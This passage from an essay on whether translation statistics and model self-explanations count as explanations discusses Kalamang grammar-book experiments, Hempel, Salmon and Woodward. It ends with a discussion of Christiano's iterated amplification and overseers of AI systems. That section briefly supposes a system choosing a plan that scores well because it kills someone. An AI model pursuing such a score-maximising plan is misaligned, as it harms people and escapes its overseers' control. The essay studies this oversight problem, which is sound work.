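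*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found evidence on the other side. In 18 models, including ones from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, a model's explanation of one answer helped to predict its other answers. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar comparison between participants and outsiders, but here the one who made the choice did better. The tasks had only two possible answers, so the result may not apply to choosing a word in a translation.

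Researchers still disagree about how to test such explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models have no access to the processes that produce their output, that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that the usual tests, which delete words from the input, don't suit these explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests rely on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. If a user asks a translation model why it chose *sestry* for the nurses, the answer may be a useful hint about how the model will treat other sentences, but the user can't assume it describes how the model chose the word.

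### Learning Kalamang from one book

If explanations of a language contain more than a summary of examples, they should help a learner who already has the examples. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, allows a fairly direct test. It has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet, but the linguist Eline Visser has published a grammar of about 500 pages and a dictionary. In the grammar, she analyses sentences like *bal se sor=at na*, "the dog ate the fish". *Bal* means "dog", *sor* means "fish" and *na* means "consume". The ending *=at* marks the object, and *se* shows that something has already happened. A reader who understands this can attempt "the fish ate the dog" by swapping the nouns and moving the ending to *bal*.

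Garrett Tanzer, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2024), gave language models a grammar book for Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a human one. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The person and the models all had both the book's explanations and its translated examples, so the scores don't show which of these was useful.

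Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated them by hand. They then tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 sentences in each direction with different parts of the book in the prompt. The scores are for chrF++, a version of the measure that also counts matching words and pairs of words:

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
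|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Its explanations without the examples | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Its translated examples, as printed | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The example sentences in a uniform format | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| The same sentences with a gloss for each word | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A few examples chosen to match each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

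For translation into English, the examples alone did as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 0.7 points more than the examples with glosses, and a handful of well-chosen examples beat both. The explanations alone were much better than nothing, but they still contain Kalamang words, and Aycock and colleagues found that the scores largely depended on how many of the words in the test sentences appeared somewhere in the prompt. They concluded that the model did not use the explanations effectively for translation. For translation from English into Guarani, a South American language that the model already knew to some extent, adding a whole grammar book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2, while adding only its examples lowered it to 25.8.

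The scores for examples with glosses complicate this conclusion. A gloss gives the meaning or function of each part of a word, such as "fish" and "object" for *sor=at*, so it contains a linguist's analysis. Adding glosses raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7. Some of that gain may come from the word meanings, which a dictionary would also supply. But counting glossed sentences as examples without any explanation is misleading.

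Aycock and colleagues also tested the model on tasks that involve grammar more directly. When it had to write the glosses itself, it got 45.4% of the word parts right with the book's examples and 40.1% with the whole book. It got 46.1% with the examples and a short list of the language's general features, such as its word order. The same combination worked best when the model had to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. So the model could make some use of grammatical information, but not in the form linguists usually write it.

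### When explanations help

A model may already know something about a real language, and the explanations in a grammar book are hard to separate from its examples. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, avoided both problems by inventing languages. They took French and Latin phrases and replaced the letters according to a cipher that kept the endings regular, with a new cipher for each of 1,400 test items. They then adapted a grammar to match. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, translated exactly this share of the items when it reasoned step by step:

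| Direction and model | Dictionary only | Dictionary and examples | Dictionary, examples and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the invented languages | 0.0% | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| Into English | 2.4% | 22.8% | 32.4% |
| Into the invented languages, after training | 0.0% | 1.4% | 62.9% |
| Into English, after training | 7.1% | 27.1% | 61.4% |

For simple plurals, the explanations raised the accuracy of translation into the invented languages from 15% to 66%, even before the extra training. The benefit nearly disappeared when a phrase required several rules at once. With feminine nouns and adjectives, for example, the model had to make the adjective feminine and then plural, and it succeeded only 3% of the time.

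The model was trained on worked solutions for languages based on French, with different ciphers from those in the test. It could then apply several rules together, but it still got at most 3% right when translating into the languages based on Latin, which were not in the training. It seems to have learned to apply familiar kinds of rules under new ciphers, but not how to use a grammar book in general.

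Later work with newer models partly supports Aycock and colleagues. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained a small Qwen3 model to use reference material by rewarding it for better translations of other languages. They then tested it on translation into Kalamang, where it scored 34.6 chrF with a dictionary, examples and passages of grammar. Without the grammar it scored 33.2, without the examples 27.3, and without the dictionary 26.3. They trained a separate version for each combination, so each version was tested with the same kinds of material it had been trained to use. But the program chose the passages by looking for strings of letters that matched the sentence, which works well for finding an example with the same word but poorly for finding the rule that the sentence requires.

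Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, removed that obstacle. They translated Xibe, spoken by about 30,000 people in north-western China, and Chintang, spoken by about 5,000 in Nepal. Linguists had already marked the grammatical structure of every sentence, so a program could select exactly the rules that applied. It presented them either as a list or as part of a step-by-step analysis that combined the words into phrases and left blanks for the model to fill in. Another language model graded how well the translations preserved the meaning, from 0 to 100:

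| Model and language | Dictionary only | With a list of rules | With a step-by-step analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters, Xibe | 55.7 | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters, Chintang | 37.5 | 43.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, Xibe | 28.7 | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, Chintang | 45.3 | 24.4 | 45.6 |

The list helped unevenly, and in one case it did considerable harm. The analysis worked better than the list in all four cases, but it contained more than the rules. A linguist had also worked out for the model which words belonged together in that sentence, which is the hardest part of applying the grammar.

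When Pei and colleagues trained smaller models to write such analyses, the models soon copied the format but often got the content wrong. One Xibe sentence describes someone who covers his ears while stealing a bell, which matches a Chinese saying about people who deceive themselves. A model analyzed it in numbered steps, citing the grammar, and translated it as "He is robbing small bells at the ear." It chose the wrong meaning for two verbs and attached the ear to the wrong verb. The analysis looked like a linguist's explanation, and a reader who knew no Xibe would have had trouble finding the mistakes.

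*Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) gives an example of how a good explanation can help a model translate. A sentence in Manchu, a close relative of Xibe, contained an ending that usually marks the object. With a short note on the ending, the model translated it as "to". With a longer note explaining that the ending can also mark a means of travel, the model correctly wrote "by". In *Explain-then-Process* (2025), language models judged sentences more accurately when the prompt included an explanation of a grammatical rule that they had written themselves. The models evidently had knowledge of the rule that they did not reliably use without the explanation in the prompt.

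Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2024, so they don't show what the leading models of late 2026 could do with a grammar book. They also measure only how much models gain from explanations, and a person might gain more. Aycock and colleagues point out that people usually learn to solve problems better from explained examples than from examples they have to figure out alone.

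### What a rule adds to a list

Much of what people say about their language does summarize usage. But like Norvig's formula for handshakes, a rule can replace a long list and cover cases the list leaves out. A complete table of the preferred order for every pair of 100 adjectives would need 4,950 entries. If subjectivity determines the order, 100 scores are enough, one for each adjective. Adding "turquoise" would then take one more score to predict its order with all the others, whereas the table would need another 100 entries. Some philosophers think explanation consists mainly of bringing many facts under a few patterns in this way.

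People and models can also cover new cases without being able to state a rule. The children who said "wugs" extended a pattern they could not state, and a neural translator can put "blue" before "flower" without having seen the two together. But stating the rule lets a teacher pass it on in a sentence, and lets a student who comes across *pared exterior* see that the rule about indoor walls is wrong and correct it. Neither the children nor the translator can do that with knowledge they cannot express.

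A few explanations also include a reason why a pattern exists, and these can be tested in ways that a summary can't. If adjective order helps listeners find the right object, for example, it should depend partly on the situation. When people are sorting a pile of big and small boxes by colour, "the blue big box" sounds much better than usual, perhaps because "big box" already names one of the groups. A ranking of adjectives by subjectivity gives the same order in every situation. Researchers can test whether the listener's needs are the real reason by changing which objects are in the room and seeing whether speakers change the order.

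## Explanation without causal knowledge

Unlike the theory that adjective order helps listeners, a table of preferred orders does not identify a cause. Philosophers disagree about whether the table can still explain anything. The modern debate began in 1948 with *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, in which Hempel and Oppenheim described explanation as answering "why?" rather than only "what?". Philosophers have since proposed several accounts of what an answer to "why?" needs, and only some require causes.

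The IBM system gives the pairing of *hear* with *bravo* a probability of 0.992, which accurately summarizes Hansard. The system's builders also knew the reason for the pairing, which makes it a useful case for comparing a summary with a real explanation.

### Showing that something was to be expected

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel treats an explanation as an argument. Its premises are particular facts and at least one general law, and its conclusion is the thing to be explained. One of his examples comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who washed glasses in hot suds and put them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims and then went back in. The hot glass had warmed the cool air inside, which expanded, and later both cooled. Together with the gas laws, these facts show that the bubbles were to be expected.

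Some laws give only probabilities. In that case, Hempel required the premises to make the outcome highly probable. An argument about *bravo* could meet this condition:

1. When *hear* produces a French word in Hansard, the word is *bravo* about 99% of the time.
2. *Hear* produced this French word.
3. So the word was almost certain to be *bravo*.

But Hempel also required a law, and the first premise may not be one. He contrasted the law that gases expand when heated with the statement that all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald. We can infer from the law that a gas nobody has heated yet would expand if heated, but the statement about the board, even if true, does not imply that a man with hair would go bald by joining. Hempel wrote that laws are not "conveniently telescoped summaries" of a finite set of data. A list of past coin tosses may be a good basis for predicting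 the next hundred, but he thought it would not explain them.

The 0.992 summarizes 40,000 sentence pairs, so by itself it is more like the list of tosses. It would be more like a law if it meant that translators in Ottawa would write *Bravo!* for any "Hear, hear!", including future ones. Mentioning a particular city need not disqualify it, since Galileo's law of falling bodies mentions the Earth. The evidence for this stronger claim would have to come from outside the table. Even then, it would not give the translators' reason, but Hempel's account does not require one.

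In the best-known objection, the height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the laws of light together imply the length of the pole's shadow. The length of the shadow, with the same angle and laws, also implies the height of the pole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that both arguments meet Hempel's conditions, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Translation tables have the same problem. A program trained in the opposite direction could learn to predict *hear* from *bravo*. But if a member shouted "Hear, hear!" and a translator then wrote *Bravo!*, the French word does not explain the English one.

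Hempel discussed a similar case. A pendulum 100 centimetres long takes two seconds to swing back and forth, and a single formula gives the time from the length or the length from the time. He acknowledged that people think the length explains the time, apparently because they can change the length at will, which changes the time. He was not convinced, because they can also change the time at will, by changing the length. Later philosophers based an account of explanation on the idea he rejected.

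The philosopher Michael Scriven raised another objection. A sudden drop in a barometer's reading indicates that a storm is likely, but it does not explain the storm. Papineau (1978) notes that rain would have followed the fall in air pressure even if the barometer had not moved. Predicting an event therefore seems to be different from explaining it, and the *bravo* entry clearly provides only a prediction.

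### Relevance and screening off

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, rejected the idea that explanations are arguments. He imagined a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the outcome is certain. But the pills are irrelevant, because he would not become pregnant without them either.

Salmon proposed that a fact helps to explain an outcome only if it changes the outcome's probability. To explain an outcome, a researcher divides the cases into groups until no further division changes its probability, then finds which group the case belongs to. The outcome's probability in that group can be low. Paresis, a disease of the brain, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never get it. Salmon thought that the syphilis still explains the paresis.

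Salmon's account helps explain rare translations. The IBM table gives *entendre* a probability of only 0.005 as a translation of *hear*, so Hempel's kind of argument could not use that figure to explain why the word appeared. On Salmon's account, the fact that the member was complaining about the microphones helps explain it, because this makes *entendre* more probable than it is for *hear* in general.

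The barometer still causes trouble, because its reading does change the probability of a storm. Salmon dealt with it through screening off, a concept he took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Within a class of cases A, a factor D screens off C from B if

P(B | A, C, D) = P(B | A, D) ≠ P(B | A, C)

In this example, A is the days near Salmon's house, B is a storm, C is a drop in the barometer reading and D is a widespread drop in air pressure. If someone already knows that the pressure has dropped, the barometer reading doesn't help them predict a storm. But if they know only the reading, the actual pressure does help, because the barometer may be faulty or, as Salmon suggested, his graduate students may be playing a joke on him.

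The same test can show how much of the link between *hear* and *bravo* comes from the parliamentary setting. The figures in this table are invented. They show how many French sentences contain *bravo* in a corpus of 10,000 sentence pairs:

| Setting | English sentence contains *hear* | English sentence does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shouts during debates | 540 of 600 (90%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| All other sentences | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 43 of 8,600 (0.5%) |
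| Whole corpus | 542 of 1,000 (54.2%) | 283 of 9,000 (3.1%) |

In the whole corpus, *bravo* is 51 percentage points more frequent when the English sentence contains *hear*. Outside the shouts, *hear* makes no difference to how often *bravo* occurs. Among the shouts, *bravo* occurs in 78% overall and in 90% of those with *hear*. Whether a sentence is a shout therefore accounts for much of the link but not all of it. The rest could come from the translators, if they write *Bravo!* more regularly for "Hear, hear!" than for "Well done!"

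Different causes can produce the same probabilities, so such comparisons don't remove the need for a separate concept of cause, although Salmon hoped in 1971 that they would. Suppose that two clerks listen to the debate, one writing in English and the other in French, and that each independently notes any applause. The applause then causes both words and screens off one from the other. Suppose instead that a single translator reads the English record, decides whether a remark expresses approval, and chooses the French word on that basis alone. The translator's decision then screens off one word from the other. The probabilities could be identical in both cases, but correcting the English record would affect the French version only in the second.

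Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, gave causes the central role in explanation. He thought something would be missing from the knowledge of Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that can predict everything because it knows every regularity in nature and the exact state of the universe. The statistician Karl Pearson might have disagreed, since he wrote in 1911 that science is only "a shorthand description". Salmon pointed out that sailors knew long before Newton that the tides follow the moon, and he thought they were right to believe that they did not understand why. He wrote that regularities without known causes "cry out to be explained". If all the lights in a district go out at once, for example, people look for a blown fuse or a fallen power line. On this view, the pairing of *hear* with *bravo* needs an explanation, however exactly a table records it.

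### Knowing what would change

The philosopher James Woodward developed the most influential causal account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He holds that explaining an outcome requires showing how it would have been different if certain factors had been different. One can work this out by imagining an intervention, which is a change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Sawing a metre off a flagpole shortens its shadow, but changing the shadow by shining a lamp on it doesn't affect the pole. On this account, that is why the pole's height explains the shadow and not the other way round.

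According to Woodward, a relationship can explain something if it continues to hold under some interventions, even if others would break it. It need not be a law without exceptions. This suits language, where customs have exceptions and change over time. On this account, the custom of shouting *Bravo!* explains the entry for *hear*, because changing the custom would change what translators write.

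The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(y | x) is the probability of *y* in cases where *x* happens to be true, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of *y* when someone makes *x* true. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, observes that Salmon's formulas do not distinguish the two, although Salmon was well aware of the difference and appealed to possible experiments.

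The invented figures show how far apart the two can be. The probability of *bravo* given *hear* is 54.2%. Now suppose that the French is always translated from the English, and that the setting is the only thing that influences both words. A clerk picks English sentences at random and inserts *hear* before the translators see them. One sentence in ten is a shout, so Pearl's method gives

P(*bravo* | do(*hear*)) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0945

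If the clerk instead keeps *hear* out of the sentences, the probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0645. The intervention makes a difference of 3 percentage points, compared with 51 in the original figures. Most of that larger gap arose because *hear* and *bravo* both occur mainly in shouts. If the debates had been in French and translated into English, the clerk's changes would have had no effect on the French, but the table would look the same.

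Patching experiments partly meet Woodward's standard for question 1, about the computation, because researchers change an activation and observe the effect on the output. They do not meet it for question 3, about usage, because nobody has intervened on what members of parliament or translators do.

### Reducing the number of separate facts

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed an account that is much more favorable to summaries. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) argued that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept. Newton's laws, for example, cover both falling apples and the orbits of planets. In *Explanatory Unification*, Kitcher (1981) described this as an unofficial view that Hempel's school had sometimes suggested, and tried to turn it into a full theory.

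In Kitcher's version, scientists explain things by "using the same pattern of derivation again and again". A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them in. The best set of patterns is small, covers many facts and puts strict limits on what can go in the blanks. Kitcher used this to argue that a flagpole's shadow does not explain its height. People can explain the size of almost any object by how it came into being and what happened to it later. A pattern that derives sizes from shadows would add nothing to that pattern, and it could not replace it because many objects have no shadow.

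The *bravo* entry does badly by this standard because it covers only one pair of words. Other summaries do better, such as the subjectivity scores that can replace a long list of preferred adjective orders. A neural network uses the same parameters to translate many words, but the pattern "multiply these numbers and choose the most probable word" is not strict in Kitcher's sense, because it would fit a wrong translation as easily as a right one. Whether the network chooses the right word depends on the particular values of the parameters, and there are millions or billions of them.

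People who know both languages can give a stricter pattern: in a conventional situation, a translator writes what speakers of the other language would say there. This covers *Bravo!* for "Hear, hear!", *casser sa pipe* for "kick the bucket", and *À vos souhaits* ("To your wishes") for the "Bless you" that follows a sneeze. A translator can also apply the pattern to an expression that no table contains, by finding out what speakers of the other language say in the same situation.

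Kitcher thought that people arrive at their causal beliefs by looking for unified explanations, and that explanations do not have to report causes that exist independently of them. Barnes (1992) objected that unification cannot account for the direction of explanation. With Newton's laws, an astronomer can derive next year's positions of the planets from this year's, or this year's from next year's, using the same pattern. Yet most people would say that the earlier positions explain the later ones. One could reply that physics has no preferred direction here, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kitcher did not hold this view.

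The pattern for conventional expressions has the same weakness. It works equally well from English to French and from French to English. To tell which word was translated from the other, one has to know which language the member was speaking.

### Explanations that name no cause

Requiring every explanation to name a cause would also be too strict. In *Because Without Cause* (2017), the philosopher Marc Lange discusses a mother who tries to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three. No cause could have made her succeed, so this explanation is stronger than a causal one.

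Part of the entry for *hear* can be explained in this way. The table gives *hear* a probability of only 0.416 of producing a French word. In the IBM models, a French word can come from only one English word, so when "Hear, hear!" is paired with *Bravo!* and no other French word is available, at least one *hear* must produce nothing. If every *hear* in the corpus were part of such a pair, the probability of producing a word could not exceed 0.5, regardless of parliamentary customs or how long the program trained.

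The same arithmetic would apply if French speakers shouted *Parfait!*, so it cannot explain why the French word is *bravo*, which depends on what they happen to shout. Lange's examples show that some good explanations need no causal knowledge, but they do not show that a correlation is one of them.

### A true summary that misleads

People usually judge translations on accuracy (whether they preserve the meaning) and fluency (whether they read naturally). Some researchers have found the two so closely correlated that judges can hardly tell them apart. Others, and many translators, think that improving one worsens the other. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) found that both views can be right because of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in a whole collection disappears or reverses within its parts.

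They used two kinds of scores. For the first kind, a neural translation model estimated the probability of the source given the translation, as a measure of accuracy, and the probability of the translation by itself, as a measure of fluency. These are the two quantities that the IBM system multiplied. For the second kind, people had marked errors, and each translation started with 25 points for accuracy and 25 for fluency and lost points for each error. Here, for example, are the scores of three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", which differ only in the verb. The model's scores are logarithms, so values closer to zero are better:

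| Verb in the translation | Accuracy, people | Accuracy, model | Fluency, people | Fluency, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *gab* | 23.0 | −10.81 | 25.0 | −56.0 |
| *habe … ausgestellt* | 24.3 | −6.13 | 24.7 | −64.0 |
| *stellte … aus* | 25.0 | −6.44 | 23.0 | −70.0 |

The first sentence is the most natural, but *gab* means "gave", which is less precise than "issued". The last sentence has the right verb, but in a tense that Germans use for this verb mainly in formal writing.

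The researchers then calculated how accuracy and fluency were correlated in whole collections, and separately among the translations of each source text, usually a single sentence. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and −1 that one rises exactly as the other falls:

| Collection | Scores from | Whole collection | Within single source texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation studies with 13 language pairs | Model | 0.625 | Mostly negative |
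| Translations by Russian learners | Model | 0.685 | Mostly negative |
| Machine translations from WMT | Model | 0.675 | Mostly negative |
| Translations by Russian learners | People | −0.085 | Mostly negative |
| Machine translations from WMT | People | 0.392 | Mostly negative |

The relationship reversed in all three collections when measured with the model's scores. With the human scores, it reversed only for the machine translations, because the learners' translations showed almost no relationship overall. More than 60% of the learners' sentences had full marks for accuracy, and more than 60% had them for fluency, which may have hidden a relationship.

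Sentence length probably explains much of the positive correlation in the model's scores. Longer sentences have lower probabilities even when they are good, so short sentences tend to score higher than long ones on both measures. The negative correlation has a partly mathematical explanation. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a translation given its source is proportional to the product of the two scores. If a translator considers only the best candidates, this product is about the same for all of them, so a candidate that scores higher on one measure must score lower on the other. Lim and colleagues found the same trade-off in most cases when they replaced the sentences with random numbers.

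This reasoning does not directly apply to the human scores, because nobody multiplies them. The trade-off was also strongest for different source texts in the model's scores than in the human scores. The two trade-offs may therefore have different causes.

Among translations of a single sentence, fluency and accuracy are usually negatively correlated. An editor choosing among such translations who knew only the correlation of 0.392 might wrongly expect that making a translation more fluent would also make it more accurate. The figures for single sentences are also only associations, so they do not mean that every improvement in fluency reduces accuracy. Correcting a misspelled word, for example, can make a sentence both clearer and more natural.

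### Learning about the world from an opaque model

If a summary can mislead even when everyone can see how it was calculated, opacity may not be the main obstacle to understanding. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that our understanding of a phenomenon is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting the model to it, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than by the model's opacity.

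One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counters occupy a board, and each counter moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even mild preferences soon produce separate neighbourhoods. A reader can understand this without knowing how the model was coded. But showing that such preferences explain segregation in a real city also requires evidence about that city, because discrimination by landlords or banks may matter more there.

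Sullivan makes the same point about neural networks. In 2017 researchers trained one to recognize skin cancer from photographs, and it did about as well as dermatologists. Doctors already had good evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so she thinks the network can help us understand the disease. A 2018 network predicted people's sexual orientation from pictures on a dating site. Its developers related the result to a theory about hormones before birth, but the network may have relied on hairstyles, glasses or the way people photographed themselves. There was little evidence for that theory, so the predictions explained hardly anything.

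The *bravo* entry supports her argument, since the IBM tables were completely open to inspection and the explanation still came from evidence about the debates.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that Sullivan's claim depends on what "understanding" means. They accept it for a weak sense, that of grasping some facts about a phenomenon with a model's help. But they argue that explaining the phenomenon with the model also requires understanding the model itself. The two photograph networks give some support to this reply. To find out whether hormones or hairstyles lie behind the predictions, researchers would first need to know which features of the pictures the network used.

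The same is true of translation. An engineer who finds the *bravo* entry knows which correlation to investigate. When a language model translates "nurses" as *sestry*, its developers would have to find out what it relied on before they could look for evidence about why Czech speakers write that way. Sullivan is right that seeing inside the model would not be enough, but opacity still makes it harder to know what evidence to look for.

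Eamon Duede takes a position between the two in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023). He argues that scientists need not understand how an opaque model found a promising connection if they then establish the connection by other means. A linguist could similarly treat a surprising translation as a hint and check it against texts and speakers.

### When conditions change

More data of the same kind would not necessarily reveal the causes. *Causality in the human niche* (Richard Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of students who spend the least time on their problem sets and get the highest grades. It would be a mistake to advise struggling students to work less, because talented students probably finish sooner and also do better in exams. Records of a million more students would show the same correlation. To identify the cause, researchers need either expert knowledge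 of the subject or a different kind of data, such as experimental results.

Language models have one advantage here, because the text they are trained on includes people's explanations of causes. A model trained on descriptions of parliamentary customs can explain "Hear, hear!" Matej Zečević and colleagues argue in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that models often answer causal questions by repeating what people have written instead of working out the answer. A repeated explanation can still be correct and useful, but the model may not use it when translating.

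Causal knowledge matters most when circumstances change. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain idealized assumptions, any system that keeps making good decisions across a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings. The proof does not apply to a system that does well only under its training conditions. Good translations of ordinary text are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned why people use the expressions in its training text.

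In the invented corpus, the figure of 54.2% is enough to predict how often *bravo* will accompany *hear* as long as the debates and the translators stay the same, and a causal explanation would hardly improve the prediction. But suppose the Speaker becomes stricter and shouts fall from 10% of the sentences to 1%. If nothing else changes, *bravo* now accompanies *hear* in only about 11% of cases. A prediction based on the old figure would be badly wrong, but someone who had the separate figures for shouts and other sentences, and knew what the Speaker had done, could work out the new one.

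If French-speaking members then start shouting *Très bien!* ("Very good!") instead, even the separate figures are out of date. Someone who knows that *bravo* appeared in Hansard because French speakers shouted it can expect, before any new debates are published, that the word will become rare, but a system that has only the correlations will keep predicting *bravo* until it has enough data from the new debates.

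## Relying on translations whose reasons cannot be checked

If a system keeps writing *bravo* after the custom has changed, a reader who knows no French will not notice. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, expect similar errors to go unnoticed in many other kinds of work as AI systems learn things that nobody can check. Translation is a convenient test case because people can do it but can't fully explain how, and anyone who knows both languages can still judge the result.

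### A skill that does not come apart

Iterated amplification is a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge. A person called the overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of an AI assistant answer them, and combines the results. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer by itself. The overseer repeats this process with harder questions, each time using copies of the newest assistant.

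In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano explains why the pieces should be small. A long, clever message might persuade even a careful person to do something harmful, but a short, simple question probably won't. Simple questions are also few enough to test. He thought researchers could search 100 million of them for dangerous ones, and he would feel fairly safe if they found none.

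Translation cannot be split up this way without losing knowledge. Someone who learned French from examples may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence and letting a translation come to mind, which is impossible if nobody is allowed to see the whole sentence. Christiano, who credits the example to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, accepted this loss. After enough rounds of splitting, the overseers might know no French and be able to recommend only consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer" and hoped that many such overseers together could still learn what they needed from books and experts.

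Dai replied in 2018 that people would lose other skills besides their French, because working out what someone wants, and how to help without taking control away from them, also depends on skills that nobody can spell out. A person with a shallow grasp of a language often fails to notice that a sentence has two meanings. Overseers who saw only fragments would therefore take requests too literally without realizing it. Learning from outside experts would raise the same difficulty, because long questions might mislead the experts and short ones would leave out too much.

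### From text to meaning to text

In Dai's version of the example, the overseer is an expert who translates better than the best program, which is a neural network trained on sentence pairs. Dai asked how people answering small questions could match even the program. The only way he could see was for each person to do the arithmetic of one small part of the network, as a "human transistor", which would make the expert's knowledge of what words mean useless.

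Christiano answered that they didn't need to imitate the network. They could go from the source text to a description of its meaning, and from there to the translation. Along the way they would ask whether a phrase is an idiom, for instance, or whether a proposed meaning fits other sentences in a database. Dai asked for an example and supplied a sentence of 20 words, which begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". Christiano's procedure for finding its meaning goes roughly like this:

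1. Cut the sentence in two, for instance after "class".
2. Ask for the most plausible meanings of each half. Whoever answers can cut that half in two again.
3. For each pair of meanings, ask what the halves would mean together and how likely anyone is to say that.
4. Do the same for every other place to cut, and compare the results.

A 20-word sentence can first be cut in 19 places, and there are about 1.8 billion ways to cut it all the way down to single words. Christiano acknowledged that working through everything would be exponentially slow, but nobody has to do so in his scheme because the trained assistants answer most questions in one step.

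Dai had chosen the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. It can mean that some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the undisciplined children were restless in general. Christiano thought his procedure would find the second meaning only after a much deeper search, perhaps through a very large database.

Dai then objected that the procedure requires linguistic skill at every step, and in iterated amplification a neural network has to learn those steps. More searching would not solve this problem. Networks could already learn to translate, but as far as he knew, none could learn enough linguistics to rebuild that ability. Learning one skill this way might therefore require learning a harder one. Christiano agreed that this limits the method in general. The later experiments with grammar books are some evidence for Dai's view, because models mostly gained more from examples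 than from a linguist's explanations, though the experiments used small or older models.

It is also unclear how such a system would learn from its mistakes. When a customer returns a bad translation, a training program can calculate how much each parameter of a neural network contributed to the error, but no such calculation exists for a tree of human answers. Another participant suggested starting from the corrected translation and asking at each step which answers would have to change. Dai replied that if the system had picked the wrong one of two meanings, the error could be anywhere in two enormous sets of answers about how plausible each meaning was. People who see only fragments can't tell when an intermediate result makes no sense, as a programmer looking for an error can. If linguists are wrong about some concept, all the overseers will make the same mistake.

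### Acting on a bare association

In the same exchange, Christiano considered a system that detects that two words tend to occur together but cannot understand why. He argued that it can only do whatever looks best given that association. He would still count this as a success for AI alignment, in the sense that the system is trying to do what its user wants. A well-meaning human assistant with the same limited understanding would do the same.

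The entry for *hear* shows what he means. Suppose an assistant knows nothing about English or French except which strings of letters occur together in Hansard. If he is asked to translate a letter about a patient who cannot hear, he will write *bravo*, however much he wants to help.

Good intentions would not help the patient either, so Christiano added that they lead to good results only if the system can also notice the facts that matter. His examples are more drastic than a bad translation. If a system can devise a plan that scores well because it kills someone, it should also be able to notice the killing and understand that it is bad, or at least risky enough to ask about first. He thought researchers could test some of these assumptions but would find others hard even to state. Some would be false in some situations, because a plan can cause harm that nothing in the system's data indicates.

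Christiano set such cases aside because he saw no way to avoid them without making the system less competitive, and he had little reason to think them worse than other mistakes. He also pointed out that a well-meaning human assistant would have the same trouble. That comparison offers limited reassurance about translation, because a human assistant would know that a cheer makes no sense in a letter about deafness, and would ask. Christiano expects a well-intentioned system to be similarly cautious, but leading models rarely detected the difficulties in the hard texts that Zouhar and colleagues collected.

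### What an overseer would have to understand

If a system acts on associations that work, its overseer needs to know what those associations imply. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define this requirement. He calls an overseer "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any computation, up to a certain size, that it might have to oversee. The overseer could be a large team of people with AI assistants.

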